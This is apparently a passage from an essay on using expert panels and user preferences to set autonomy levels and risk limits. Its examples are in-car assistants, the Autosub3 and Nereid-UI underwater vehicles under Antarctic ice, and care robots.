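- Level 1: the system makes suggestions.
- Level 2: the system acts once the user approves.
- Level 3: the system acts unless the user objects.
- Level 4: the system acts.

They also listed 12 characteristics that might affect the right level, including safety risk, privacy, urgency and "magicality", which means that an action feels effortless and exceeds the user's expectations.

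Next, 126 licensed drivers, 115 of them in Germany, chose one or more levels for each of 14 functions and rated every function on all 12 characteristics. The experts supplied the attributes and the users supplied the preferences, a division of labour similar to the one proposed earlier for specialists and the public. The average level for most functions was between 1 and 2. Weather updates had the highest average, at 2.77, and starting a movie had the lowest, at 0.53. Higher levels were associated with lower ratings for safety risk, social risk and loss of privacy.

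The researchers trained several models to predict the chosen levels from the ratings. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of users' choices that it predicted, and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The best of these models scored 0.42, compared with 0.37 for predicting all five levels every time and 0.43 for a model given only the function's name. On functions left out of the training, no model scored above 0.40, and predicting every level scored 0.38.

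The models were better at ranking functions. For functions left out of the training, predicted and actual average levels correlated at between 0.61 and 0.73. A designer could therefore learn that weather updates suit more autonomy than movies do, but not what a particular driver wants. Differences between functions explained only 20% of the variation in preferences, which is the most that a tool recommending one level per function can account for. Another 20% came from differences between people, and the remaining 60% came from individual tastes for particular functions and from noise.

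Zepf and colleagues built such a tool, in which designers rate a function with sliders and see the predicted levels. Nine experts tried it on adjusting a mirror, opening a window and giving information about the vehicle. They liked its structure and thought it was a good starting point, but found the dimensions "somewhat vague", especially social risk, privacy and situational context. Different experts might therefore rate the same function differently.

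The definitions support the complaint. The statement for time consumption is that the function can be executed "quickly or slowly", so a person can strongly agree without indicating which. The statement for privacy is that the function may involve a violation, but it is unclear whether a small chance of a serious leak should rate higher than a certain but trivial one. The experts also found urgency hard to separate from safety risk, so a designer could count the same concern twice.

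Clearer scales would help, such as "takes less than five seconds" instead of a level of agreement. Since all nine experts rated the same three functions, comparing their ratings would show which definitions need the most work. The experts also noticed that the prediction changes as the sliders move, so a designer who wants Level 4 can adjust the ratings until the tool predicts it. The tool could prevent this by hiding the prediction until the designer has finished rating.

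### Faults under the ice

The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton asked specialists only for judgments of fact about Autosub3, an underwater research vehicle. It wanted to send the vehicle under an Antarctic ice shelf, and had lost its predecessor, Autosub2, under another in 2005. Earlier risk assessments had come from a single person close to the development team, and Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) acknowledged that this was open to criticism. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) set out a more formal process.

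The specialists considered 63 faults that had occurred on earlier missions. For each one, they estimated the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, list eight specialists with between 1.5 and 20 years' experience, none of whom had worked for the Southampton centre. (Their introduction mentions ten, as does a later paper, so perhaps some answered together.) The specialists' averages over the 63 faults differed widely:

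| Environment | Lowest average | Highest average | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.002 | 0.072 | 34 |
| Coastal water | 0.003 | 0.098 | 31 |
| Sea ice | 0.017 | 0.282 | 17 |
| Ice shelf | 0.071 | 0.393 | 6 |

Some of the disagreement among experts came from an ambiguity in the question. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes a network failure near the coast. Some experts assumed that the vehicle would drift onto a beach, where a crew could recover it, while others assumed that it would hit rocks. The organisers had not specified the type of coastline because it varies so much. They could have asked about beaches and rocks separately and then estimated how common each is.

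The open-water answers can be checked against the missions that produced the faults, which all took place in open water. The vehicle survived all 63 faults. The highest average from any one specialist, 0.072, implies about 4.5 losses, and the chance of seeing none would be at most 1%. The panel's overall average of 0.022 implies 1.4 losses, and the chance of none could be as high as 25%. The highest answers therefore seem too pessimistic, unless that specialist pictured worse conditions than the actual missions had. A similar record could not be used to check whether a specialist had given legality too much weight.

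Brito and Griffiths divided the specialists into optimists and pessimists and built a model from each group's answers. The chance of surviving to distance *r* is

S(*r*) = Π (1 − P(*e*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all faults that occurred before that distance. P(*e*ᵢ) is the judged probability that fault *i* leads to loss, and *n*ᵢ is the number of events in the record that had reached at least that distance. For example, a fault with a probability of 0.5 and 40 such events multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − 0.5/40, or 0.9875.

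The centre's director would accept a risk of up to 20% of losing the vehicle on the scientists' preferred plan in water free of sea ice. The estimated risk was 53% under the optimists' model and 86% under the pessimists'. The engineers then redesigned a faulty actuator and excluded from the estimate the faults on the mission in which it had failed. Because most of the risk came early, they also planned to monitor the vehicle for the first 43 kilometres before sending it under the ice. These changes brought the estimated risk within the director's limit.

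According to Brito and Chang, the decision to go ahead relied on the optimists' model. For ice shelves, that model used the answers of only two of the eight specialists. One of the other six was classed as a pessimist despite an average of 0.072, almost the lowest on the panel, because the researchers grouped people by how they used the whole probability scale. Averaging all eight, or showing the director how the result changed with each person left out, would have made the decision depend less on the choice of group.

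### What happened on later missions

In January 2009, Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. On its fifth mission of the campaign, it struck the ice 55 kilometres in but reached open water, and the crew recovered it. Three specialists from the centre judged that such a collision had a 58% chance of causing a loss. With that fault added, the modelled risk was about 9% for the two missions the scientists still wanted. The director approved them and both succeeded.

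The vehicle returned to the glacier in February 2014, according to the British Oceanographic Data Centre, and Marine Technology News reports that it has since been retired. Its survival in 2009 is weak evidence for the model, because a single safe return would be unsurprising whether the chance of survival was 80% or 50%.

Brito and Chang had data from more missions for Nereid-UI, another under-ice vehicle. Before it entered service, five specialists estimated the probabilities of 113 possible failures. For a five-hour mission, the optimists' estimates implied an 82% chance of success and the pessimists' 55%. Over 16 missions, those rates would give about 13 and 9 successes. The vehicle completed 15, and a software configuration error stopped the other.

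Brito and Chang nevertheless conclude that the pessimists were more reliable. Their test compares the predictions with six successes instead of the actual 15. They got six by multiplying the probability of exactly 15 successes in 16 attempts, 0.38, by 16. With the correct count, the chance of at least 15 successes is 19% on the optimists' figures and 0.1% on the pessimists', so the results favour the optimists.

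Nine of the missions lasted about two hours or less, which made success more likely. Adjusting for the actual durations raises the predictions to about 14 and 11, and the optimists are still closer. But some missions only tested deployment and recovery, so their success is weak evidence about the risk on a long trip under ice. An organiser needs results from comparable missions to know which specialists to trust about such trips.

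The panel's estimates can also be adapted to conditions it did not consider. For sea ice, the panel assumed ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick covering half the surface, and a ship able to break ice two metres thick. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* uses a network of conditional probabilities to adjust the estimates for other ice and other ships. This avoids convening a new panel for every voyage, although the adjustments also rely on expert judgment.

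### What to change for a different machine

The loss of an unoccupied research vehicle falls mainly on its owner, so the centre's director could set the acceptable risk using the costs of the vehicle and its operation. The specialists never had to say how much a loss mattered. With an autonomous car, nobody has the same standing to accept a risk on behalf of a cyclist.

An in-car assistant mostly affects the people in the car, so users are the right people to ask about songs and seat positions. Their preferences vary widely, so a manufacturer can let each driver choose how much the assistant does without asking. Overtaking needs different treatment because a driver who is happy for the car to overtake without asking cannot consent for the people in other vehicles.

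A care robot affects patients, their families and care staff. Patients have the most at stake when a robot weighs their autonomy against their health, but only ethicists took part in the GenEth test. An organiser could first collect cases from patients and carers, including times when a reminder felt like nagging or when somebody should have insisted, and then give them to the ethicists.

An expert panel's answers are needed for longer when a system gets feedback less often. Users can accept or undo an in-car assistant's actions several times on one trip, so records of use can soon replace the experts' first guesses about what people want. Underwater vehicles complete perhaps a few dozen missions in several years, so their operators have to rely on specialists for much longer. A care robot's records can show whether a patient took a medicine after a second reminder, but not whether the robot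 should have given that reminder.

The supply of specialists also differs between these fields. Southampton could recruit experienced operators from other institutions because several countries already had underwater vehicles. The Nereid-UI panel also answered ten seed questions, so its organisers could weight members by how well they answered. Participants in the workshop on in-car assistants averaged about five years in their field, which is another reason to update its results with data from use. Ethics has plenty of specialists, but organisers have no past outcomes against which to score their moral judgments.
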